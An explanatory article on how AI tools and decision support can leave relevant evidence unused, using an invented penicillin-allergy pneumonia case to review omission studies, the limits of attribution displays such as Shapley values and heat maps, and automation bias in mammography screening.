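# Detecting Evidence That an AI System Ignored

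## What it means for an AI system to ignore evidence

An AI system that gives advice, writes a summary or answers a question works from a body of material, such as a patient's record, a set of research papers or the results of a web search. It can fail by stating something false or by leaving relevant material unused. In the second case, the output may contain nothing false for a reader to catch. Much of the research on this failure comes from medicine, where clinicians use decision support, software that offers advice about a particular patient when a decision is being made. A laboratory analyser gives the clinician a number to interpret. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that decision support supplies the interpretation itself, such as a suggested diagnosis or an estimate of risk. By the time the clinician reads that interpretation, the software has already used some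 of the evidence and left the rest unused.

The failure is common enough to matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from clinicians who checked 147 AI-written chart summaries and found 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), omission rates exceeded error rates in 29 of the 30 models.

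### A patient with pneumonia

We use one invented case throughout. A 58-year-old woman comes to hospital with a cough and a fever of 38.9 °C. Her chest X-ray shows an infected patch low in the left lung, and her white cell count is high. The pneumonia is mild. Her electronic record includes a scanned letter from eleven years ago, sent by a hospital in another city, which records that her throat swelled and her blood pressure collapsed minutes after a dose of penicillin. Nobody copied this into the record's allergy field, which is blank.

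An AI tool connected to the record recommends amoxicillin, an antibiotic in the penicillin family. A bar chart next to the recommendation shows long bars for the fever, the X-ray and the white cell count, but no bar for the letter. A junior doctor must approve the prescription or change it.

The bar chart is an attribution display, meaning a heat map, chart or highlighted text that shows how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Every bar may be accurate. The three findings do point to pneumonia. NICE's *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to hospital)*, a summary of the national guidance for England, lists amoxicillin as the first-line drug for a mild case. For patients with a penicillin allergy, it lists doxycycline or clarithromycin instead, so the letter should change the choice of drug even though it has no bearing on the diagnosis.

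The letter's hiding place is also plausible. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of the US Veterans Affairs health system, includes among its examples relevant information buried in hundreds of pages of scanned documents.

### When evidence counts as neglected

An AI system has ignored evidence if the evidence was available to it and should have changed its output more than it did.

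Evidence is available to an AI system only if the system could have reached it. If a letter existed only in a filing cabinet in another city, no system could have used it, and the fault would lie in the record. The letter was available if the system could have opened a scan of it, even if it never did.

Whether evidence *should* have changed the output is a judgement about the case, and the tool's behaviour cannot settle it. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) give the example of a lender who turns down a loan without checking the applicant's credit report. We suspect the decision because we already hold that a credit report must count in loan decisions. Similarly, clinical guidelines establish which evidence should count when prescribing.

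This condition also excludes evidence that a system weighed and rightly discounted. Penicillin allergies are a good test because many recorded ones are wrong. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) reports that around 6% of people have a penicillin allergy label on their records, and that up to 90–95% of those labels are thought to be inaccurate. False labels also do harm, because patients then get alternative antibiotics that may treat a serious infection less well. Suppose the old letter had recorded only nausea, and a later clinic note reported that the woman had taken a test dose of penicillin with no reaction. A tool that read both documents and still recommended amoxicillin would have worked correctly, though its screen might look exactly the same as before, including the three bars.

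How much a tool should change its output in response to evidence depends on the harm an error could do as well as on how likely the evidence is to be true. Even if nine allergy labels in ten are wrong, a tool still has reason to consider them. On those figures, roughly one label in ten or twenty marks a genuine allergy. Few genuine allergies would end in death, but some reactions can be fatal, and there is little reason to run that risk when doxycycline is available. The letter in the example also describes a severe reaction, which is much stronger evidence than a label alone.

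The last condition includes the word "enough" because evidence can influence a system a little or a lot. For example, the tool might score each antibiotic out of 100 and recommend the one with the highest score. Without the letter, amoxicillin scores 90 and doxycycline 70. With the letter, amoxicillin drops to 80. The letter had an effect, but the tool still recommends amoxicillin.

Evidence can affect a language model's computation without changing its answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, gave three models a prompt that said a footballer played for his old club but also included his current Wikipedia page, which named his new one. They then tracked each club's score through the models' layers, the successive stages of computation that lead to an answer. When a model wrongly answered with the old club, the page had still raised the new club's score. But the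 old club's score fell far less than it did when the model answered correctly, and in one model it did not fall at all. In another model, the new club led in some earlier layers but lost its lead in the final ones. The study did not intervene in the computation, so the cause of this pattern remains unknown.

### Four points where evidence gets lost

Information about the allergy can be lost at four points between the scanned letter and the patient. Each loss needs a different remedy, and different people can notice it.

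An AI tool may never receive a scanned letter, because it may read only coded fields and typed notes. It can miss typed text too. Partners eCare's *Allergy Documentation*, a tip sheet for hospital staff, warns against entering allergies as free text because such entries do not trigger decision support, although a human reader would understand them. Staff can also enter information incorrectly. NHS England searched three years of incident reports because staff had recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, an unrelated drug with a similar name, and found 315 relevant reports. One of those patients received penicillin and died.

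If the tool could not open scans, the people who connected it to the record left the gap, and the tool did not, strictly speaking, ignore anything, though the harm to the patient is the same. Staff who know which fields feed the tool could spot the gap in advance. Otherwise, a doctor who opens the scans would have to catch it, or the patient herself, if someone asks her about allergies. It is different when a system could have fetched the evidence but did not. Walters and colleagues asked the model gemma-4-31b to check 50 sports claims that had gone out of date. When it had to find the right page in a list of search results, it endorsed 14 of the false claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the page directly into the prompt, it endorsed none.

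An AI system can receive evidence and still not use it. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) documented this with prescribing questions built from real hospital records. In one case, GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient whose heparin allergy was listed in the prompt. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models corrected 85.4% of such violations, so in most cases they could use the information but had not. The paper calls these oversight errors and distinguishes them from reasoning errors, in which a model fails to draw a conclusion from what it was given. For instance, a model might prescribe a drug that the kidneys must clear to a patient whose blood test points to poor kidney function. In both kinds of error, the evidence doesn't affect the prescription as it should, and a reader who sees only the prescription would struggle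 to tell which kind occurred.

A doctor who has read the letter will see that amoxicillin is wrong, but not whether the tool never received the letter or received it and didn't use it. To find out, someone has to check what the tool received and then run the case again without the letter. If the recommendation stays the same, the letter had no effect on it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues include this test among the basic questions for any explanation, asking whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision.

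Systems differ a good deal in which of these two losses is larger. *VELD-QA* (2026) compared models given the right pages of a long document with models given pages found by a search. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points when the search found every page needed, but 35 to 39 points when it missed one, so their main problem was missing evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, lost 19.9 points even when the search found every needed page, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of those errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. *MemTrace* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI systems, had results similar to Gemini's. Of 300 hard questions, a simple search failed to reach the evidence for 21. For another 220, it reached the evidence but the system still did not solve the question.

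Researchers who look only inside the system divide this stage further. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) distinguishes failures to locate the evidence, select it, integrate it and convert it into an answer. A doctor at the bedside would see the same result in each case, which is that the patient's allergy made no difference to the answer.

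**The tool uses the letter but does not mention it.** It correctly recommends doxycycline, but its note reads "pneumonia, start doxycycline" without mentioning an allergy. Two days later, another doctor sees a second-choice drug with no reason given and switches the patient to amoxicillin. Because the letter changed the recommendation, it does not meet the definition of neglected evidence. The tool has still committed a system omission, the wider term for failing to use, report or flag something that it should have. A pharmacist might wonder why the patient is not on the usual drug, but otherwise only comparing the note with the record would reveal the omission. When the tool's output is only a summary, the failure consists entirely of leaving the allergy out of the text.

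**The system gives no alert and the reviewer does not act.** Suppose no tool recommends a drug. The doctor picks amoxicillin, and the prescribing software, which is meant to warn about allergies, shows no alert because the allergy field is blank. The doctor takes the lack of an alert as clearance and signs. This is a reviewer omission, in which a person fails to notice or act on something because the system did not point to it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) treats it as one of two forms of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. The other form is an error of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice. A doctor who approves the tool's amoxicillin recommendation in the original example makes both errors, by accepting a bad recommendation and failing to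 look for the allergy.

Doctors overlooked allergies long before they had software, so a missed allergy is not always due to automation bias. To show that the software contributed, a study needs a comparison group who prescribe without it, which Lyell and colleagues included in their experiment. On the ward, a pharmacist or nurse who reads the record without relying on the alerts is best placed to catch the mistake. If they miss it too, the patient's reaction may be the first sign.

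### Wrong statements and missing ones

If the tool had written "no known allergies", the doctor could have checked it, but the actual output contained no such statement. Lin and colleagues explain that to find false statements, a checker takes each claim in the text and looks for support in the source. For omissions there is no fixed set of claims, so the checker must go through the source, decide which facts belong in the output, and then see whether they are there.

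Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a system that answers questions about research papers. They had scientists question it about papers they had written, so the scientists knew the material. From 68 questions and answers, the team derived a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten more scientists then judged answers about their own papers, first freely and then with a checklist drawn from the schema.

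The schema separates correctness from completeness, so an answer can be correct but incomplete. One question was how the performance of a set of microphones had been characterised before use. The system named the four measurements correctly but left out the calibration settings, equipment and test conditions. The experts held that omitting those details would mislead a reader, although nothing in the answer was false. The schema also has entries for larger gaps, "ignored whole section" and "ignored whole paper". Four of the ten scientists noticed an ignored section unaided, and one more did so with the checklist. One of them found this kind of failure especially worrying because readers who did not know a paper would have to read it closely to discover that the system had skipped an important section, and people use such a system largely to avoid that reading.

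The study was small and its system ran on Mixtral, an old and modest model, so its error count does not show how often current systems make errors. The scientists could see the gaps because they had written the papers, an advantage over ordinary readers that does not depend on the model.

The study also shows that the contrast can be overstated, because people may not check even statements that are easy to check. The system often invented details of citations, which anyone can look up, but only one of the ten scientists set out to verify the citations without prompting. Several others found fabricated citations after following the checklist's instruction to look for them.

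Two numbers measure how well a person or a method finds such problems. The detection rate, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of cases with a real problem that are flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that are flagged. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the detection rate for cancer from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the false-alarm rate was 1.5% with or without it. Neither number means much alone, because a doctor who rejects every recommendation from the pneumonia tool will catch every ignored allergy but have a false-alarm rate of 100%.

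The detection rate is also harder to establish for neglected evidence than for cancer, because it requires a count of the problems that everybody missed. The screening trial could follow the women and count the cancers that were found between screenings. An unread allergy letter may never be noticed, because if the woman takes the amoxicillin and tolerates it, nobody has a reason to open the scanned letter.

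## Why displays of what a system used hide what it ignored

The bar chart beside the amoxicillin recommendation had no bar for the penicillin letter, and the letter had in fact made no difference to the tool. A doctor couldn't tell this from the missing bar alone, because an attribution display can also omit evidence that the tool did use. Some omissions come from how the scores are calculated, and others from how the software draws them.

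### How software computes the scores

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one input, runs the model again and records the change. If amoxicillin scores 90 on the full record and 40 without the X-ray, the X-ray gets a bar of 50. If amoxicillin still scores 90 without the letter, the letter gets a bar of 0.

A system that writes text has no single score of this kind. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability that the model would write its original answer again, word for word, if it had only some of the documents. This measures how much each document supports the answer the system gave, even if it should have given a different one. If a summary leaves out the allergy, removing the letter will often barely change the probability of that summary, so the letter scores close to 0.

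Leave-one-out tests an input only when all the others are present. A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, tests it in every possible combination:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the full set of inputs, $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the inputs in $S$, and the square bracket is the change in output when input $j$ is added. If the inputs arrive one at a time, the Shapley value is the average change when $j$ arrives, taken over all possible orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ arrive before $j$.

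Ten documents form 1,024 subsets, and each subset needs its own run of the model. For longer lists, software usually estimates the values from a sample of the subsets, as the popular SHAP family of methods does. These estimates can be unstable. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a SHAP explanation whose list of important features changes with the random seed.

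Anyone setting up either method must also choose a baseline, which is what the model receives in place of a missing input. The baseline might be a zero, a black image or a set of values from other patients.

Gradient methods leave every input in place and measure how fast the output would change if one input moved slightly. Imagine a tool that treats all temperatures above 38 °C alike. At 38.9 °C its gradient for temperature is zero, because 38.8 or 39.0 would give the same output, even if the fever was what made the tool suspect an infection. Integrated Gradients, a more elaborate method, deals with this by moving from the baseline $x'$ to the patient's values $x$ in small steps and adding up the slopes on the way:

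$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 37 °C, the path crosses the steep part of the curve around 38, so the fever gets its credit.

Heat maps apply these ideas to the parts of an image. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) describes an early method that slides a rectangle over the image, covering one part at a time, and records how far the model's confidence falls at each position. A later method, RISE, covers the image with many random patterns and averages them, giving more weight to those that left the model confident.

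Grad-CAM, a common method for medical images, builds a map from values inside the model. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of a finding's score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to a network that reduces a chest X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10, so each cell of the map covers a square 32 pixels wide. They also point out that in this type of network, the map's values before negatives are set to zero add up to the finding's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore shows where the evidence for the score lies,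 but it is not an independent check on the score.

Each map also covers only one finding. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a radiology model, notes that questions about a collapsed lung and rib fractures produce different maps of the same X-ray. A user who asks only about the lung therefore won't see a map for the ribs.

### What the drawing removes

When Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, it discards evidence against the finding. An area that lowered the pneumonia score then looks the same as an area that had no effect on it.

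Colouring a map removes more information, because software often rescales each map so that its strongest point gets the hottest colour. A map that peaks at 40 and a map that peaks at 0.4 can then look equally red. Within one map, a region with a value of 5 disappears into the background if another region has a value of 100. Sakowicz mentions a related problem in pictures with several objects of the same kind, where one prominent object can "monopolize" the map. The threshold between marked and blank areas also affects what a map shows. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared maps with experts' marks by using a single fixed threshold to turn each map into boxes. For Integrated Gradients, the boxes covered on average 22% of the area that the experts had marked, but 76% when the researchers tuned the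 threshold for each model.

If a patient's record has 400 entries and a system displays only the ten that most influenced its recommendation, the reader can't see the other 390. Some of those had a modest influence and some had none, but together they may outweigh the ten shown. The selection can also be deliberate. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a rejected applicant how much more she would need to earn, but not that she would have got the loan if she were a man.

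Even a complete and accurate list would not distinguish the ignored allergy letter from irrelevant entries. Most of the 400 entries have no bearing on the choice of antibiotic and should score 0. The letter would also score 0, because the score measures how much influence an entry had, not how much it should have had.

### What a zero can mean

A small example shows how little we can conclude from a zero. A model has two yes-or-no inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs 0 or 1. The baseline sets both inputs to 0, meaning absent. In the case we are examining, both are present.

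Suppose first that the model's rule is "*a* or *b*", so the output is 1. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both inputs 0. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. In each order, the input added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each input gets 1/2.

If the rule is instead "exactly one of *a* and *b*", the output is 0 when both are present. Removing either input changes the output to 1, so leave-one-out gives each input −1. The Shapley values don't show this effect. The input added first raises the output to 1 and the second returns it to 0, so each input contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, which averages to 0.

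Finally, add an input *c* that the model never reads. It changes nothing in any combination, so it scores 0 under both methods.

| Rule | Input | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | *a*, *b* | 0 each | 1/2 each | Yes |
| Exactly one of *a* and *b* | *a*, *b* | −1 each | 0 each | Yes |
| Either rule | *c* | 0 | 0 | No |

Even when an input's leave-one-out score and Shapley value are both 0, the system may not have ignored it. For example, a system might output 1 when exactly one of three inputs is present and 0 otherwise. With all three present, the output is 0, and it stays 0 if we remove any one of them, so every leave-one-out score is 0. The Shapley values are also 0, because the three inputs are interchangeable and so must have equal values, and those values must add up to the output minus the baseline output, which is 0. Yet removing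 any two of the inputs changes the output to 1.

These results depend partly on the baseline. If an absent input stands for an even chance of 0 or 1, the Shapley values for "exactly one of *a* and *b*" become −1/4 each. But changing the baseline does not remove the problem in general. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even when Shapley values average over the possible values of the absent inputs, an input that matters to the prediction can get a value of exactly 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no inputs from four up, there are functions in which an irrelevant input gets the largest score. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance are different measures. That seems fair mathematically, but a doctor who reads a missing bar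 as "this did not matter" can still be misled.

Cases of the "*a* or *b*" rule are easy to find in a hospital. Suppose the woman's record contained both the scanned letter and a typed note from her family doctor about the same reaction, and the tool read both and correctly recommended doxycycline. If either document were removed, the tool would rely on the other. Leave-one-out would therefore give both documents 0, and a reader of the chart could conclude that the allergy played no part in the recommendation, even though the recommendation depended on it. Shapley values would split the credit between the documents. But if ten documents repeated the allergy, each would get a tenth of the credit, and all ten might score too low to appear on a short list.

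A zero or a missing bar may mean that the model ignored the evidence, that another document supplied the same information, or that opposite effects cancelled out. A zero gradient may mean only that the curve is flat at the patient's value. A missing bar may also mean that the display left out a small score or that the item never reached the tool.

### Why a better formula would not fix this

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much broader result, showing that these failures can occur in realistic models as well as in odd little functions. The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model adds together a separate function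 of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

For such methods, any attribution value for an input is compatible with any way the model's output might respond when that input moves slightly from the patient's actual value. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model for every combination of response and attribution value.

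A tool whose output depends only on temperature illustrates the proof. Suppose the patient's temperature is 38.9 °C and every baseline patient's temperature is well away from that. By completeness and linearity, the attribution for temperature must equal the output at 38.9 °C minus the average output for the baseline patients. Let the output be 60 at all temperatures between 38.4 and 39.4 °C, so that small changes make no difference. We can still choose the outputs outside that range. If we choose them so that the baseline patients average 60, the attribution is 0. If they average 20, the attribution is 40, although the output near the patient's temperature is the same. We can also make the output climb steeply through 60 at 38.9 °C and set the baseline average to 60. The attribution is then 0, even though a tenth of a degree changes the output.

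Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell a model that responds to the input from one that does not. The detection rate they can guarantee across all such models is no higher than the worst false-alarm rate, so they can guarantee no better performance than a coin toss.

The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around the patient's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the argument extends to inputs that take separate values, provided there are more than a few, so it does not cover the yes-or-no example above. The class of models must also be able to show any of the behaviours in question near the patient and to follow connected straight-line segments elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

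A worst-case theorem may not describe how trained networks behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients could be used to predict which changes would affect the output, and in which direction. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. This matters when researchers treat a score near zero as evidence that an input had no effect. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

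Attributions still have uses. When a model is linear, common attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. A plain gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change in an input would alter the output. In the experiments, gradients and other local methods did much better than guessing on some of the datasets that were tables of numbers, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple rules there. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. A complete method also still divides the gap between this patient's output and the baseline among the inputs, as it is defined to do.

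Another option is to skip the attribution and run the model repeatedly with different input values. Bilodeau and colleagues work through an example with ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which the model was sensitive to those pixels, with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for a small image classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

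### Tests of medical heat maps

Chapagai and colleagues tested heat maps on an unusually large scale. They trained two image classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, then tested them on 25,554 other X-rays from the same hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each X-ray had up to twelve possible findings, so each classifier made 303,768 decisions.

The maps often highlighted the wrong place. For 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the better classifier and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists landed inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

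The researchers then tested whether the maps could warn of errors. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers reported were false, depending on the classifier and the hospital. For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest. They scored each warning signal by how often it ranked a correct decision above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. At the training hospital, the maps scored 0.484 and 0.524 for the two classifiers, while the classifiers' own confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the maps to a detector based on confidence made almost no difference at any hospital, and the statistics rule out a gain of more than 0.011.

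Missed findings are the errors closest to neglected evidence, and the maps did contain some information about them. When a convolutional classifier missed a finding, its heat map was more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was truly absent. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these as near misses, in which the classifier picked up some evidence but not enough to report the finding. The classifier's confidence score already captured most of this information. When the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from the new hospitals, the maps improved detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of classifier and hospital.

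A doctor would rarely benefit from that, because it requires maps for findings that the classifier did not report. At Stanford, the convolutional classifier detected only one of 121 cases of fluid in the lungs (0.8%). A display that draws maps only for reported findings would have shown nothing for the other 120. The study's measure was also rather crude, because a map centred on the wrong lung would still count as concentrated on the chest.

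Xiong and colleagues first established what the model had used. They asked six models that can read images whether a chest X-ray showed a certain finding, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly. They then edited the image to remove the finding from the area that experts had marked, and kept the question only if the model changed its answer. They also edited the rest of the image and required the answer to stay the same. This left 3,940 cases in which the answer demonstrably depended on the marked area.

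Eleven existing attribution methods did poorly at marking the image areas that an expert had boxed as relevant. The score was the area shared by the map and the expert's box, divided by the total area the two covered. When the models answered directly, the best existing method averaged 39%, 23% and 14% on the three datasets. The method that scored 39% found nearly all of the relevant area, but only by marking far too much of the image, which left little unmarked area to interpret as ignored. A new method by Xiong and colleagues, which blacks out named parts of the anatomy in turn, raised the scores to 54%, 33% and 15%. It counts only the parts whose removal makes the answer less likely, so it also drops evidence against the answer.

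The design excludes cases where a model overlooked a finding, because those would have led to wrong answers, which the researchers discarded. The filter was also severe, leaving only 2.3% of the direct questions for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Still, if maps so often miss an area that the model certainly used, a blank area is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

The developer's figures for Harrison.Rad 1.5 are much better. The highlighted region fell on the relevant area in 90.2% of chest cases and 78.7% of bone and joint cases. The model is newer, and the measure was more lenient than the overlap score. But the evaluation compared the highlighted regions with radiologists' boxes and did not check whether the model had relied on what was inside them. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* likens the misses to a search error, in which the model's attention never reaches the right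 place, but they could equally be errors in the highlighting.

### Tests of citations and source scores

Systems that answer from documents usually show what they used through citations. A citation can be correct, in that the document supports the claim, even if the model took the claim from somewhere else. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, adds a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped pieces of the model's internal computation between the two runs to see which pieces switched the citation on or off. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The computation that determined this seemed to run partly in parallel with the computation that produced the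 answer.

On 6,808 questions that required several documents, the model answered 55% correctly but cited all the necessary documents, and no others, in only 0.1%. That figure is somewhat too low because the count missed citations in an unexpected format, such as "from Document 1". Larger models may well cite better. Still, the result shows that a model can answer correctly while its citations leave out documents that the question required. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) adds two reasons why a source may go uncited. An instruction to give one source per sentence discourages the model from combining several, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

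Software can also calculate credit for sources after the answer is complete. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model to break the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point, then divides the credit using Shapley values. If the answer omits the allergy, no key point covers it, so the letter gets no credit for mentioning it.

In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) looked directly for ignored documents. They gave three language models ten documents per question, in the order a search system had ranked them, and used Shapley values to estimate how much each document contributed to the answer. They counted the top-ranked document as largely ignored if it was not among the three that contributed most. This happened for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the search system, the model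 and the dataset.

Those percentages probably include some documents that were redundant rather than ignored. Randl and colleagues note that retrieved documents often overlap. If any one of the ten documents would be enough to give the answer, each gets a Shapley value of 1/10, and chance decides which three rank highest. The count is also reliable only if the search system ranked the documents well. If its top document was irrelevant, the model was right to ignore it.

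A model's memory can create the same ambiguity. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers "Paris" whether or not it has a passage that names Paris. Agreement with the passage does not show that the model used it. This is another case of the "*a* or *b*" rule, but here one of the two inputs is what the model learned in training, which no list of sources can include.

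To separate the influence of a passage from that of the model's memory, Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passages altered to contradict its memory. On 120 questions, the model followed the passage 75 times and its memory 37 times, and gave some other answer 8 times. ContextCite, which estimates each source's contribution by removing random parts of the text, scored 0.868 at predicting whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, where 0.5 is guessing. The sample was small, but the result supports the view that attributions can answer a narrow question well. The test covered only cases in which the passage and the model's memory disagreed. When they agree, it is impossible to tell from the answer alone which one produced it.

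## How marks on an image draw attention from the rest

A doctor who knows that a blank area on a heat map proves little may still look at that area less, because a person with limited time starts with the marked places and may stop there. People may also find the lack of a mark reassuring because they assume the software checked the area and found nothing. This reassurance can happen even when the whole image is blank, whereas drawing someone's eyes away from a tumour requires a mark somewhere else.

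Most of the evidence comes from mammography, the use of breast X-rays to screen for cancer, where follow-up can reveal cases that everyone missed.

### Why people are slow to notice what is absent

Some of the earliest evidence came from pigeons. In *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, Sainsbury (1969) trained them on two displays that differed only in a feature present on one of them. The pigeons learned to tell the displays apart if the one with the feature led to food, but not if the one without it did. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect.

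Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom exercise with a similar result. Students look at pairs of numbers and find out by trial and error which one counts as correct. Most students work out the rule within ten trials when the correct number has a certain feature, but hardly any do within 20 when it lacks that feature. This is a teaching exercise rather than a controlled study, but anyone can repeat it.

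Vision has a related asymmetry. People find a circle with a line through it equally fast no matter how many plain circles surround it. But they take longer to find a plain circle among circles with lines each time another circle is added, as if they were checking them one by one.

People also overlook gaps in an argument or a diagram. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, such as the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people should have given much more weight to the remaining category of "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive to what was missing. They also judged a cause more important when the researchers split its branch in two, so the space a cause took up on the page affected how important it seemed.

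The bar chart in the pneumonia example is like a tree with a branch removed, because the doctor has to think of allergies unprompted. The chart doesn't even have a bar for "everything else".

### Computer-aided detection

Long before current AI systems, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked people's eyes as they did a simplified version of the task, searching for the letter T among Ls. People shown CAD marks searched less of the image and missed unmarked targets more often.

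Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, used a task closer to clinical practice. They pasted images of tumours into real mammograms and trained volunteers who were not radiologists to find them. Their first experiment used no marks and tested how the rarity of cancers affected detection. Volunteers missed 0.7% of the cancers when half the images contained one, but 10.2% when only 2% did. Earlier eye-tracking research suggests that when targets are rare, people mostly miss them because they give up before their eyes reach the right place.

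In the second experiment, some images had a red box, and the researchers told the volunteers that any cancer would most likely be inside it. Each of the 24 volunteers saw 5,000 images in which cancer was rare. Of the 100 cancers, 60 were inside a box, 20 were on an image with a box somewhere else, and 20 were on an image with no box. Later experiments repeated the comparison with several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign, which is closer to what radiologists look for.

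| Share of cancers missed when targets were rare | No software | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known type of cancer | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Several kinds of mass | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

With one known type of cancer, the volunteers did worst when there was no box at all. This looks more like false reassurance than distraction, because if marks did harm only by drawing the eyes away, a box in the wrong place should have caused the most misses. The volunteers also answered quickly on cancer-free images without a box, taking 0.67 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds in the first experiment, where boxes never appeared. The comparison is rough, because different people took part and the second group saw five times as many images with rare cancers, so practice or boredom may have affected their speed.

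The result was different with several kinds of mass. A box in the wrong place did the most harm, and people missed no more cancers on unboxed images than a separate group working without software. Both mechanisms therefore seem real, but which one matters more depends on the task.

Radiologists are also affected. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* describes a 2006 study by Stephen Taplin and colleagues, in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. Of the cancers the software had not marked, they found 37.4% without CAD but only 30.1% with it. Of those it had marked, they found 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. Their overall detection rate for cancers that appeared within a year barely changed, at 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it, so someone who looked only at the average would have missed the drop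 for unmarked cancers.

In the sessions with CAD, radiologists found 83.1% of marked cancers and 30.1% of unmarked ones, a gap of 53 points. Most of that gap also existed without CAD, because the cancers that the software didn't mark were also hard for people to see. Measuring the harm from CAD therefore requires comparing detection of the same unmarked cancers with and without it, and the rate was about 7 points lower with CAD.

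CAD became common in the United States despite such results. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the benefit people had assumed, as the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026).

### Eye tracking with newer AI

Newer systems give each suspicious region a score for how likely it is to be cancer. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tested one with 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions. The radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without the AI, while a camera tracked their eyes.

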